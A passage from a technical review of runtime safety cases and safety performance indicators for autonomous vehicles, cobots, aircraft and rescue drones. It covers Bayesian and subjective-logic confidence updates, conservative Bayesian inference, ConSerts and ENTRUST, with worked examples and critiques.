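Monitoring, assessing and updating a claim have different requirements. For example, a safety case might claim that a robot arm never presses on a worker harder than the permitted force. A robot with a good force sensor can monitor this claim, but to assess it, the software must also know which part of the body the arm touched, since a push that is harmless to the shoulder may injure the face. If the factory fits a sharper tool, somebody has to update the claim by lowering the limit, then revise the claims that depend on it.

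The study also offers reusable argument patterns for cobots and proposes adding a digital twin, a model of the robot updated with its operating data. Indicators suit cobots well because many of their safety limits are physical quantities that a sensor can measure; by contrast, no standard gives a number for how unusual a road closure may be.

Even in a factory, some important quantities are hard to measure. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) combines the robot's speed, its distance from parts of the worker's body, and the direction the worker's head is facing. Head direction is used as a proxy for attention, but a worker can face a robot while thinking about something else.

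### The cone that nobody counted

Missed detections are the hardest thing to measure. When a detector misses a cone, its output is the same as if there were no cone, so the system doesn't record the miss. To count misses, engineers need ground truth, which is a reliable record of what was there.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an indicator that uses ground truth to check a traffic-cone detector. The detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests, or 95.66%. In each camera frame, software divides the number of missed cones by the number of cones within a set distance. If the result is 0.5 or more, the frame counts as a violation. The software adds up the results over ten frames and uses them to update confidence in the claim about the detector.

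This worked because the car was driving in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. On a real road, the software would not have the actual number of cones to divide by. The indicator also has the same weakness as the runway barrier. It counts a frame with no cones as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would raise confidence in the cone detector.

One partial remedy is to compare sensors. Koopman suggests that a car with three types of sensor could go with the majority and record how often one of them disagrees. Frequent disagreements, or disagreements about one type of object, would show that a sensor is worse than the safety case assumes. But the record leaves out misses that all the sensors share. Suppose that in 10,000 closures the camera alone misses six, and all three sensors miss another nine because a new barrier is low and dark. The record would show six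 misses, which is within the limit of one in 1,000, although the camera actually missed 15, which exceeds it. And if two sensors miss the barrier and the third sees it, the car would record the correct sensor as the faulty one.

A car can also catch some of its own mistakes a moment later. If it first detects a cone from 25 metres away, the cone was almost certainly there at 40 metres too, so the software can count this as a late detection. This doesn't help with cones the car never detects, which are the most dangerous ones.

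People can label recorded images afterwards, which gives a much better record of what was there. But if the car saves images only when it notices a closure, labellers never see the closures it missed, and the detector will look almost perfect. Saving images at random avoids this bias but leaves far more to review. If one random clip in 500 shows a closure, people would have to look through 1.5 million clips to find 3,000 closures, the number in the original test. The developer could use the city's permit records to find closures instead, but these would leave out emergency repairs and crews who never applied for a permit. Labelling is also too slow to warn a car that is approaching the cones, though it can still be used to correct the safety case.

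The third option is a proxy, a measurable sign that tends to accompany misses. Koopman's examples are objects that the software classifies with low confidence and objects that flicker between two classifications. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's check for images outside the range of the tests is another. Proxies are quick and need no labels, but they don't catch mistakes that the detector makes with high confidence. When low sun hides the cones and the detector still reports high confidence, neither of Koopman's proxies changes. A proxy can also stop tracking misses after an update, because a retrained detector may report higher confidence without being more accurate. UL 4600 requires developers who update the software to consider whether the indicators need updating too.

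### Rare accidents and past work

Accidents are easier to count than missed cones, but they are too rare for us to check a claim quickly. A fleet that performs 400 taxi operations a day would need almost seven years to complete a million. The indicator for wet, dim conditions would take just as long, because only 40 of the 400 daily operations would count towards its 100,000.

Even then, the result is weak evidence. A fleet whose true rate is exactly one excursion per million operations has about a 26% chance of two or more in the first million, which violates the indicator even though the fleet meets its target. A fleet with twice that rate has about a 41% chance of one or none, which satisfies the indicator. Developers therefore depend on leading indicators such as barrier failures, which happen more often. But they need accident data to check how well barrier failures predict accidents,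 so the recalibration that UL 4600 recommends is slowest for the rarest outcomes, which are often the worst.

Claims about past work are difficult for a different reason. "The design review found all the hazardous errors" is about work that finished before the car entered service, so no sensor can observe it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use bug reports as counter-evidence to such claims. A serious bug shows that the claim was false, but an absence of bug reports may only mean that nobody looked, or that the company discourages its staff from reporting problems.

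For unknown hazards, Koopman proposes counting surprises, meaning events that reveal a gap in the requirements or in the description of the car's operating conditions. At the road works, this count could test J1, the justification that every hazard in the analysis traces to one of the car's three tasks. If engineers keep finding closures that caused trouble in ways the analysis did not cover, the analysis was incomplete. Someone has to examine each event and decide whether it was a true surprise or an ordinary software bug, so the count depends on their judgement and on how thoroughly they investigate.

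Herd and colleagues suggest reassessing claims like "the training data are representative" on a schedule. Between reviews, software can lower the confidence in a claim as its evidence ages, or monitor the incoming data for changes that call for an earlier review.

### Indicators that check the other indicators

A safety case may have hundreds of claims, and only some will have indicators. Ratiu and colleagues treat "these indicators are enough to keep the case valid" as a claim that could itself be false. They list eleven ways to challenge it. For example, the indicators may not cover enough of the case, the warnings may come too late, or the response may not work. They also propose eight meta-SPIs, which are indicators about the indicators.

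The simplest higher-level indicator detects an accident that happened without any earlier violation of a lower-level indicator, which means the leading indicators failed to predict it. Another detects when an indicator is violated again before engineers have finished analysing the earlier violations, a sign that the safety team can't keep up. Others detect violations whose cause nobody can find, and violations that continue after the company has responded.

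Waymo's closed-lane incidents show how the last kind of indicator could help. The October incidents happened after the June software update, so they would have violated an indicator of whether the response had worked. The 9 November incidents happened three days after Waymo adjusted where its cars could drive, so they would have violated an indicator of whether restrictions prevent further violations. When a restriction fails, Ratiu and colleagues call for tighter restrictions immediately and, if necessary, grounding the fleet.

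The eight meta-SPIs have not yet been tested on a real fleet, and each needs an accident or at least one violated indicator before it can detect anything. If the cone detector and the sensors that check it all miss the same low, dark barrier, every indicator stays satisfied, including the meta-SPIs. A developer can look for such blind spots by sending cars past closures at known positions and checking whether the indicators register every miss, but this covers only the kinds of barrier that somebody thinks to put out.

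## How is confidence in a claim recalculated from operating data?

Under UL 4600's definition, a violated indicator makes its claim false. This rule is easy to program and needs no statistics, but it discards most of the information in the data. The road-works indicator allows 10 late detections of the cones in 10,000 approaches, so a fleet with 11 late detections gets the same result as one with 500, and a fleet with 10 gets the same result as one with none.

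Herd and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no indicator can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged, so a year without violations adds no support until people review the case. A yes-or-no result also doesn't show how much the risk has changed. Several methods therefore replace it with a number that software recalculates as data arrive.

### Updating a barrier

Denney and Pai use Bayesian updating, which combines an estimate made before operation (the prior) with operating data to give a revised estimate (the posterior). Their example, which uses illustrative figures, is again the barrier that disengages the self-taxiing aircraft's machine-learned perception, for instance when something obscures the centreline markings.

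This barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. Denney and Pai use a beta distribution to describe the probability that it will work next time. The distribution is a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. Beta(α, β) has a mean of α ÷ (α + β), so 24 successes and 8 failures give Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 0.75. The curve is wide enough that values from about 0.6 to 0.9 are plausible.

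After approval, the operators relax the barrier, so the perception stays engaged for longer when the aircraft strays. Over the next 10 operations the barrier fails 4 times, judged by its original requirement. The update simply adds the new counts to the old ones:

Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 30 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.714

The barrier worked in only 60% of the new operations, but the estimate falls by less than four percentage points because 32 tests outweigh 10 operations. If the barrier kept working 60% of the time, it would take 64 operations for the estimate to fall to 0.65. This slow adjustment is reasonable if nothing has changed, since a barrier that works 75% of the time has about a 22% chance of failing at least 4 times in 10 operations. But the operators changed the barrier, and the 32 tests were run on a setting no longer in use. Starting again from Beta(1, 1), which treats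 every success rate as equally plausible, would give Beta(7, 5) and a mean of 0.58.

The software puts the new estimate back into the bow-tie diagram to find the effect on safety. It also updates the estimated chance of the threat, obscured markings. Before operation, this estimate was 0.05, the mean of Beta(10, 190). The barrier can fail only when the markings are obscured, so four failures mean they were obscured at least four times. The updated distribution is Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 0.067.

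| | At approval | After 10 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the markings are obscured | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| Chance that the barrier then fails | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| Chance of both | 0.0125 | 0.0190 |
| Estimated runway excursions per 100,000 operations | 1.60 | 2.39 |
| Risk category | Low | Low |

The chance of both events rises by a factor of 1.52. The estimate for excursions rises by a factor of 1.49, which Denney and Pai call the risk ratio. This is slightly less, presumably because some excursions would start with a controller malfunction, whose probability hasn't changed. The risk category stays the same because each category covers a wide range of probabilities, so somebody who looked only at the category would miss an increase of almost half.

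The operators then let the aircraft stray further and start emergency braking later. The braking now works about 96% of the time, and the estimate rises to 24 excursions per 100,000 operations, ten times the previous estimate and fifteen times the original. This exceeds the target level of safety, although no aircraft has left the runway. Emergency braking matters so much because it is the last barrier, whatever the original cause. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the risk ratio over time and using the slope as an indicator of practical drift.

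Denney and Pai's example contains an inconsistency that a real system would have to fix. They assume that the starting figure of 1.60 per 100,000 meets the target, but the indicator they derive for the same conditions allows only 1 per 100,000.

The six operations without a failure are also counted in two incompatible ways. They count as six successes for the barrier, which implies that the markings were obscured, but as six operations with visible markings for the threat. If the markings were visible in those six operations, the barrier failed all four times it was needed, and the chance of both events rises by a factor of 1.78 instead of 1.52. If the markings were obscured in all ten operations, it rises by a factor of 2.18.

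Finally, the prototype passes only the mean of each curve up the diagram and leaves out the spread. The barrier's estimate moved by about half a standard deviation, so the ratio of 1.49 looks more precise than ten operations can justify.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Herd and colleagues keep that spread visible by using subjective logic, a system for calculating with uncertain opinions. An opinion about a claim consists of three numbers that add up to 1. Belief is the share of support for the claim, disbelief is the share against it, and uncertainty is the share that the evidence hasn't settled. With r observations in favour and s against, they are:

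belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional starting weight, and a larger value would make uncertainty shrink more slowly. A detector that passes 8 checks out of 10 has an uncertainty of 0.167, while one that passes 8,000 out of 10,000 has the same success rate but an uncertainty of 0.0002.

The traffic-cone detector found 2,334 cones in its tests and missed 106, which gives the opinion in the first row below. The second row shows a ten-frame window with 8 passes and 2 violations. A violation is a frame where the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones.

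| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before operation | 0.9558 | 0.0434 | 0.0008 |
| One window with 2 violations | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Tests and window added together | 0.9551 | 0.0440 | 0.0008 |
| The same after a penalty of one-sixth | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.0008 |

The third row uses cumulative fusion, which adds up the counts. Two bad frames in the ten-frame window barely change the result, because the tests contain 244 times as many observations. Herd and colleagues want a violation to have an immediate effect, so they add a second operation, the refuting challenger, which moves a share of the belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. The share grows with the disbelief in the window. For the last row, the share is assumed to equal that disbelief, which is one-sixth.

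A window without violations contains no evidence against the claim, so belief in the claim can only grow, but it grows slowly. Under the same assumption, the detector would need about 8,900 clean frames to recover from those two bad frames. Herd and colleagues chose this imbalance deliberately, because they regard a violation as a possible sign that the claim is false and a period without violations as only weak evidence that it is true.

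The result is therefore no longer a probability in the ordinary sense. Suppose a detector has one violation in every 1,000 frames. After 100,000 frames it has passed 99.9% of them, but belief in it would have fallen to about 0.11. Each penalty removes a share of all the belief accumulated, and windows without violations don't restore it fast enough. If the safety case allows one violation in 1,000, the software would reject a detector that meets its requirement. Gradually discounting old evidence, including penalties, would reduce the problem.

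The choice of starting uncertainty also has a large effect. Herd and colleagues added uncertainty to the first opinion to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data. This is sensible, but an uncertainty of 0.1 would make 2,440 test results count for no more than 18, so operating data would change the opinion very quickly.

In addition, the tests count cones while the windows count frames, and a frame passes even if the detector misses 40% of the cones in it. A detector that did this in every frame would never violate the indicator, and the software would keep raising its confidence value for a claim based on finding 96% of cones.

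Herd and colleagues tried the method on simulated drives. In one, the detector missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others. Belief in the claim dropped at once, recovered slowly, and ended lower than it began, with less uncertainty. In a drive without violations, belief rose as uncertainty fell. After a short drive at night, much of the uncertainty remained, correctly indicating that the software needed more data.

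These drives show that the formulas behave as intended when a simulator supplies the position of every cone. Herd and colleagues didn't compare belief with later accidents, so the drives don't show whether low belief predicts danger. The method also assumes that windows are independent, although two successive windows may show the same cones from almost the same place. One hidden cone could then cause several penalties, and one easy stretch of road could count as a long run of successes.

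### A risk estimate that follows the weather

The methods above revise a claim after the system has been operating for a while. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates the risk at each moment from current conditions. It relies on relationships fitted beforehand in simulation, and Hartsell and colleagues leave learning from operating data to future work.

Their main example is a simulated car that may meet a pedestrian or another vehicle in its path. A neural network that uses camera images should slow the car in time. If it doesn't, emergency braking based on radar is the last barrier. The software multiplies how often each threat occurs by the chance that the network fails to deal with it, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the chance that the braking fails:

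collision rate = (pedestrian rate × chance the network fails + vehicle rate × chance the network fails) × chance the braking fails

Each of these chances depends on the conditions. To estimate the network's chance of failure, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenarios in which another vehicle was the only threat, and counted how often the network failed when a camera was blurred or blocked, or when a monitor reported unusual images. Rain was the important condition for the braking, because it adds noise to the radar. The braking worked about 83% of the time in the lightest rain and only about 5% in the heaviest. Once the car is approaching something too fast, a collision is therefore almost six times as likely in the heaviest rain as in the lightest (0.95 ÷ 0.17).

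The formula assumes that the barriers are independent given the conditions the software measures. Rain can affect both the cameras and the radar without violating this assumption, as long as the software measures the rain. A low, dark obstacle that both fail to detect would violate it.

For the evaluation, the car drove through 46 scenes with different weather, and Hartsell and colleagues added camera faults and excessive brightness. *ReSonAte* reports an average of 0.829 collisions per minute over 608 simulated runs. The changing estimate fit the collisions much better than this fixed average, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. If the runs were independent, this difference of 30.9 means that the observed collisions were about 26 trillion times (e³⁰·⁹) as probable under the changing estimate. The fixed average did worse even though it had an unfair advantage, since Hartsell and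 colleagues calculated it from the collisions it was supposed to predict.

In six scenes run 20 times each, the estimated and observed rates differed by at most 0.29 collisions per minute. Estimates above one collision per minute tended to be too high, which is the safer direction for an error. But a few of the 46 scenes also seem to have supplied data for the fitting, so the test wasn't completely independent.

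A second example, an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, is more preliminary. When one thruster lost power, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its other thrusters. Hartsell and colleagues were still checking these estimates against more simulations.

The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs are much slower. They increased the time for one processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. If a car at 50 km/h had to wait for them before braking, it would travel another 2.7 metres. At the road works, the car's margin on a wet road is about 1 metre, so the monitors would have to run alongside the driving software without delaying it.

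*ReSonAte* has the strongest evidence of the three methods because it compared its estimates with what happened next. This was possible because the simulated car crashed almost once a minute. A car fit for public roads crashes so rarely that the same comparison could take years.

### Starting beliefs and rare accidents

With few accidents to learn from, the result depends heavily on the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that engineers often choose a complete distribution for the prior, such as a beta distribution, partly because it makes the mathematics easy. This adds assumptions that nobody has justified, and they can determine the result when the data contain no failures.

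They propose conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable prior that is consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. They have no view on how the other 10% is distributed. The least favourable prior puts all of it just above the human death rate, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. If h is the human rate per mile and n is the number of miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is:

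0.9e^(−hn/100) ÷ (0.9e^(−hn/100) + 0.1e^(−hn))

With h at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, confidence rises from 90% to 95% after 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles to reach 95%. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior, gave 275 million. Good evidence from design and testing can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, but the developer has to justify starting at 90%.

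If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 1.6 billion miles with the same 90% starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below one in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre might always burst. The least favourable prior gives the good car exactly this rate, so a death is very strong evidence that the car is a bad one. If the assessor raised the limit to one in 10¹² miles, the requirement would fall to about 920 million miles. Nobody can measure either limit, so the result of even a conservative method can depend on an assumed number.

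The method can also handle changes to the software, which Denney and Pai's simple addition of counts can't. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, which is in effect what adding old results to new ones assumes, the new version needs no further miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

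The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the monitor has never failed, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes these two kinds of failure. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know which kind it was can regain 95% confidence once the monitor has made enough further correct decisions.

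An assessor who starts with the same beliefs but knows the kind of failure may never regain confidence. Those beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor never fails in that way, so one such failure would rule out the good monitor. To regain confidence, the assessor must also justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure. The less detailed log therefore leads to more confidence for no good reason, even though both assessors reason conservatively.

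Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may doubt calculated probabilities for rare events. They partly address this by relying on the risk ratio. If emergency braking is three times as likely to fail as they assumed, both the old and new estimates for excursions triple, and the ratio stays at 1.49. This makes the ratio useful for detecting drift, but it can't show whether the original risk was acceptable, and it is wrong if the errors affect only some of the causes. Denney and Pai have not yet tried combining their method with conservative Bayesian inference.

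### Implausible results

Calculated confidence can also mislead when software combines many claims into a single figure. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for NASA. For each method, they tried to construct a case in which it gave an implausible answer, and succeeded for nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example didn't suit the purpose.

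In one of Graydon and Holloway's cases, a system has 21 hazards, and there is good evidence that its designers have dealt with each. The calculated support for the top claim is 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replace the evidence on one hazard with a result that counts strongly against the system. The support only falls to 0.765, because the evidence on the other twenty hazards outweighs that result. When they then describe nineteen of the hazards as one, without changing the system or what anyone knows about it, the support drops to 0.079.

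Another method calculated the confidence that a system was safe because its designers had eliminated every hazard on a list. Reducing the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered the result only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Graydon and Holloway assessed methods for deciding whether to approve a system, so their findings don't apply directly to updates during operation. But one of the nine methods uses belief, disbelief and uncertainty, as Herd and colleagues do, and a runtime method that combines many claims could hide a bad result in the same way. In the road-works case, if confidence in detecting the cones fell to 5% while confidence in path planning and safe stopping stayed at 95% each, the unweighted average of the three would still be 65%.

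There was also little evidence that any of the methods worked in practice. In one of the few experiments, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. When they rated the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The method's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much, which is mildly encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters. Graydon and Holloway want to see whether different people get similar results, whether acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

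Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of these failures come from using numbers where logic is needed. In their approach, people first look for reasons to doubt the argument and check that every claim follows from the ones below it. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes. The system with strong evidence against one hazard would fail this check, so nobody would calculate a reassuring 0.765 for it.

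The method also multiplies confidence in the evidence by confidence in the condition that makes the evidence relevant. If confidence is 90% in the evidence on the listed hazards and 85% in the list's completeness, the result is 76.5%. If confidence in completeness were 0.1%, the result would be 0.09%, which is far more sensible than 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby now combine confidence in individual claims with formulas that depend on how the claims relate to each other, and in some cases they take an average. They used to recommend multiplying everything, but twenty independent claims at 95% each then give only 36% (0.95²⁰), which makes a large case look hopeless. They acknowledge that under the new method one weak claim among many may have little effect on the total, which is why the logical check has to come first.

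That check is harder to guarantee during operation, because people carry it out and the data may change every second. The strict combining rule can partly replace it if the software treats any claim below a set level of confidence as unsupported. In the road-works case, the 5% confidence in detecting the cones would then leave the top claim unsupported.

### Numbers that call for a review

Mistakes in these calculations matter less if people use the results only to decide what to investigate. Bloomfield and Rushby use numbers to find claims that passed the logical check but are weaker than the rest. Herd and colleagues suggest that a safety manager could investigate a claim when disbelief in it exceeds a limit, or that engineers could collect more training images when confidence in a detector drops.

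To keep the system from switching back and forth, Herd and colleagues would let a trigger act only if the drop lasts for a set time or number of observations. This delays the response, although they designed the method to apply a penalty promptly. The delay is acceptable when deciding whether to retrain the detector, but not when the car may be heading towards cones it hasn't detected.

A false alarm then takes some of an engineer's time, but confidence that stays too high can still do harm because nobody reviews the claim. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the simplest rule as a second trigger, so that eleven late detections in 10,000 approaches would lead to a review even if the calculated confidence had hardly changed. If the developer also recorded what each review found and occasionally reviewed high-confidence claims for comparison, the records would show over several years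 whether low-confidence claims are more often faulty.

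## How can a system use its own safety case to choose a safe behaviour?

A vehicle that has to act within seconds can't wait for a review by engineers. Wei and colleagues' tool re-evaluates parts of a safety case during operation, but it only reports whether the case is still valid. In other engineers' designs, the system uses the result of such a re-evaluation to choose what to do next.

A system can use its safety case to choose a safe behaviour in two main ways. With conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), engineers make the safety argument for several behaviours before operation, and software selects the best behaviour whose conditions currently hold. In ENTRUST, a method from Calinescu and colleagues, the safety case is incomplete when operation begins, and software produces the missing evidence after each change.

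### A certificate with conditions

A ConSert uses AND and OR gates to connect guarantees, demands and runtime evidence. Guarantees are the safety properties a system can provide, demands are the guarantees it needs from other systems, and runtime evidence consists of conditions that the system's own monitors check. By evaluating these gates, software can work out which guarantees hold at any moment without processing the full safety argument.

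Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, design certificates for two trucks in a platoon. A person drives the leading truck. Software controls the speed of the truck behind, which saves fuel by staying close. The smallest safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance:

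gap = v_F × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_F + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_F) − v_L² ÷ (2 × b_L)

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, and a is the rate at which the follower might still be accelerating during that time. The follower can count on braking at a rate of at least b_F, and the leader can brake at a rate of up to b_L. The follower gets the leader's speed by radio, so it depends on a measurement from another manufacturer's truck.

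| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Reported speed is within 2 km/h of the true speed | Wheel-speed AND engine-speed measurements are healthy |
| Leader | Reported speed is within 4 km/h | Engine-speed measurement is healthy |
| Follower | Safe platooning with a small gap | Radio delay is under 300 milliseconds AND own speed measurement is healthy AND leader's speed is within 2 km/h |
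| Follower | Safe platooning with a larger gap | The same, but leader's speed is within 4 km/h |
| Follower | No safe platooning | None |

If the leader's wheel-speed measurement fails, the leader can guarantee its speed only to within 4 km/h. The follower's guarantee for the small gap then fails too, so its software selects the larger gap. At 80 km/h, with a leader that can brake at up to 9.81 m/s², the extra 2 km/h of possible error adds about 1.2 metres to the gap, which is a much smaller loss than ending the platoon.

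Without runtime evidence, the developer would have to assume the worst case. If the radio delay could occasionally reach one second, the trucks would always need a gap at least 15 metres longer than a 300-millisecond delay requires. A ConSert lets them use the shorter gap whenever the radio link is good enough.

Each manufacturer can have its certificate approved separately, before anyone knows which trucks will meet on the road. The approval covers every row of the table, so the trucks never have to construct a new safety argument. Reich and colleagues give the follower overall responsibility for safety, because it is the only truck that can bring the platoon to a safe state if the radio link fails.

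The more serious the hazard, the more trustworthy the monitors must be. Reich and colleagues rate an unsafe gap ASIL D, the strictest level, so the developer needs equally strict evidence for the monitors that prevent it. They work through the design of the certificates but don't report a road trial.

### Dependability identities for drones

The EU-funded SESAME project, which ran from 2021 to 2023, applied ConSerts to teams of robots and combined the ConSerts with executable digital dependability identities (EDDIs).

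A digital dependability identity is a machine-readable package that accompanies a system or component. It has an assurance case at its centre, linked to the requirements, design models, safety analyses and evidence that the argument relies on (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022, *SafeDrones*). An executable digital dependability identity (EDDI) adds monitoring and diagnosis during operation, so it can recommend a response.

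The onboard version of the safety case is much smaller than the original. Reich and colleagues describe it as containing only what the system needs to check its conditions and respond. A drone therefore doesn't evaluate its whole safety case while flying, and in-flight checks won't reveal an error in the parts left out.

Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Partner Project*, use EDDIs and ConSerts on three drones that search a disaster area for people. Each drone's certificate depends on how accurately the drone can navigate (within 0.5, 0.75 or 1 metre) and on whether its reliability is high, medium or low. The possible behaviours range from continuing the mission to an emergency landing. The pairings in this table are invented, but they show how such a certificate works:

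| Behaviour | Navigation accuracy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and accept extra tasks | Within 0.5 m | High |
| Continue with own task | Within 0.75 m | High or medium |
| Hold position | Within 1 m | High or medium |
| Return to base | Within 1 m | Low |
| Emergency landing | Any | Any |

The software uses the first row whose conditions hold. Navigation has four possible results (one of the three accuracies, or none) and reliability has three, so there are only 12 combinations, and a reviewer can check the response to each before the drone flies.

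Another certificate covers the whole mission. If one drone has to leave, software checks whether the others can take over its area. The mission then continues as planned, continues with the tasks redistributed, or ends incomplete.

The reliability level comes from SafeDrones, which combines estimates for the battery, motors and processor in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures can bring down the drone. Some estimates change with sensor readings. For example, the processor's expected time to failure depends on its temperature:

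expected time to failure = reference time ÷ e^((E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T_ref − 1 ÷ T))

Both temperatures are in kelvin, E is a property of the failure process and k is a physical constant. Aslansefat and colleagues use a reference time of 1,000 hours at 29°C. With their values, the expected time falls to about 340 hours at 60°C.

### When satellite positioning fails

Suppose a drone is continuing its mission, navigating to within 0.5 metres, when its security software detects that someone is falsifying position data. The guarantee in the certificate for satellite positioning holds only if there is no such attack, so the drone can no longer guarantee navigation to within 0.5 metres.

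The next option is collaborative localisation, in which nearby drones detect the affected drone with their cameras, estimate its distance and calculate its position. If their cameras and the radio links are working, the navigation certificate can still guarantee 0.75 metres. Under the invented table, the drone would carry on with its own task but stop accepting extra ones.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested a similar attack and chose a more cautious response. Their attacker sent false messages through the Robot Operating System (ROS), the software that passes data between a robot's programs, diverting a drone from its search path. The security software detected the attack immediately. The certificates then triggered collaborative localisation, and another drone guided the affected one to a precise landing without satellite positioning. Landing makes sense even if the drone can still navigate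 accurately enough to continue, because an attacker who can falsify one kind of message may be able to falsify others.

The backup, collaborative localisation, may also be vulnerable. The drones share its data over ROS too, so the attacker might be able to falsify the helpers' messages. A false satellite signal strong enough to reach all three drones could also mislead the helpers about their own positions. The certificate needs a condition that the two navigation methods are independent, which would be hard for a monitor to check.

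Detection also depends on trees of possible attacks that engineers prepare in advance. The software traces each alert from the leaves of a tree towards the attacker's final goal, so it can't follow an attack that is missing from the trees. Nikolaou and colleagues give no rates for missed attacks or false alarms.

### What the drone results show

Nikolaou and colleagues report that drones were available for 91% of the time with the SESAME software and 80% without it. Both figures come from one scenario, in which a hot battery suddenly drops from 80% charge to 40% after 250 seconds. Without SESAME, the drone returns to base for a new battery, which takes an estimated 60 seconds, while a drone with SESAME keeps flying and finishes its mission at about 510 seconds. The battery change is about 12% of the 510 seconds, which roughly accounts for the difference in availability.

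However, the drone is allowed to keep flying until its estimated probability of failure reaches 90%, which happened just as the mission ended. If the estimate was right, about nine in ten drones in the same condition would have failed by then, which is hard to accept above people who need rescuing. An estimate that was far too high would be a poor basis for deciding whether to fly. Either way, the gain in availability came from accepting more risk, so it doesn't show that the drone became safer.

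Aslansefat and colleagues used the same 90% limit in 2022 and noted that it could vary with the mission and the time needed to land. Their battery model has only four levels, so the estimated risk jumps when the charge falls below 75%, though the real risk presumably changes more smoothly.

The other main result is that the drone raised its accuracy in finding people to 99.8% by descending when its detector's results became too uncertain. SESAME's software estimates this uncertainty partly by comparing the camera images with the detector's training images. The uncertainty exceeded the limit of 90% at the higher altitude and fell to about 75% after the drone descended.

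Nikolaou and colleagues don't give the accuracy before the descent, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A rule to always fly low might have worked as well, though the search would have taken longer. The detector was 75% uncertain yet 99.8% accurate, so its uncertainty score clearly isn't the probability of a mistake, and engineers would have to set the score's limit by experiment.

Either figure may have come from simulation, because the project used both real flights and simulations, and Nikolaou and colleagues don't say which produced each result. The mission time of 510 seconds was an assumption. The battery fault was probably scripted, since Aslansefat and colleagues had scripted one at the same 250-second mark three years earlier.

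CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, the EU's public summary of the project, mentions industrial evaluations with significant improvements for robotics engineers but gives no figures.

### Completing a case during operation

ConSerts suit systems with a few behaviours that engineers can examine one by one. ENTRUST is for systems with so many possible settings, or so much uncertainty about their surroundings, that engineers can't gather all the evidence beforehand.

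An ENTRUST case starts from a template whose top claim is that the system always meets its requirements. Two claims support this one. The first is that the current settings meet the requirements, and the second is that after a change the controller will find and apply new settings that do. Before operation, engineers fill in the evidence that doesn't depend on the settings, such as a proof that the controller can't get stuck, and leave placeholders for the rest.

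Calinescu and colleagues' main example is an underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean with three sensors. It has four requirements:

- **R1:** It takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels.
- **R2:** Its sensors use no more than 120 joules over the same distance.
- **R3:** Among the settings that satisfy R1 and R2, it uses the one with the lowest cost, which combines energy use and travel time.
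- **R4:** If it finds no suitable settings within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, its speed goes to zero.

Engineers can verify R4 in advance because it applies whatever the sensors do. Evidence for R1 to R3 is available only once the vehicle is running, because it depends on how quickly each sensor is measuring.

At the start, sensors 2 and 3 are on, each taking 4 measurements a second, and the vehicle travels at 2.8 metres per second. It covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds and takes about 29 measurements, enough to leave 20 good ones if at least 70% are accurate. Sensor 3 then slows to one measurement a second. The total falls to about 18, so the vehicle would miss its target even if every measurement were accurate. The software responds in five steps:

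1. **Monitor.** It detects the new rate and updates a mathematical model of the sensors.
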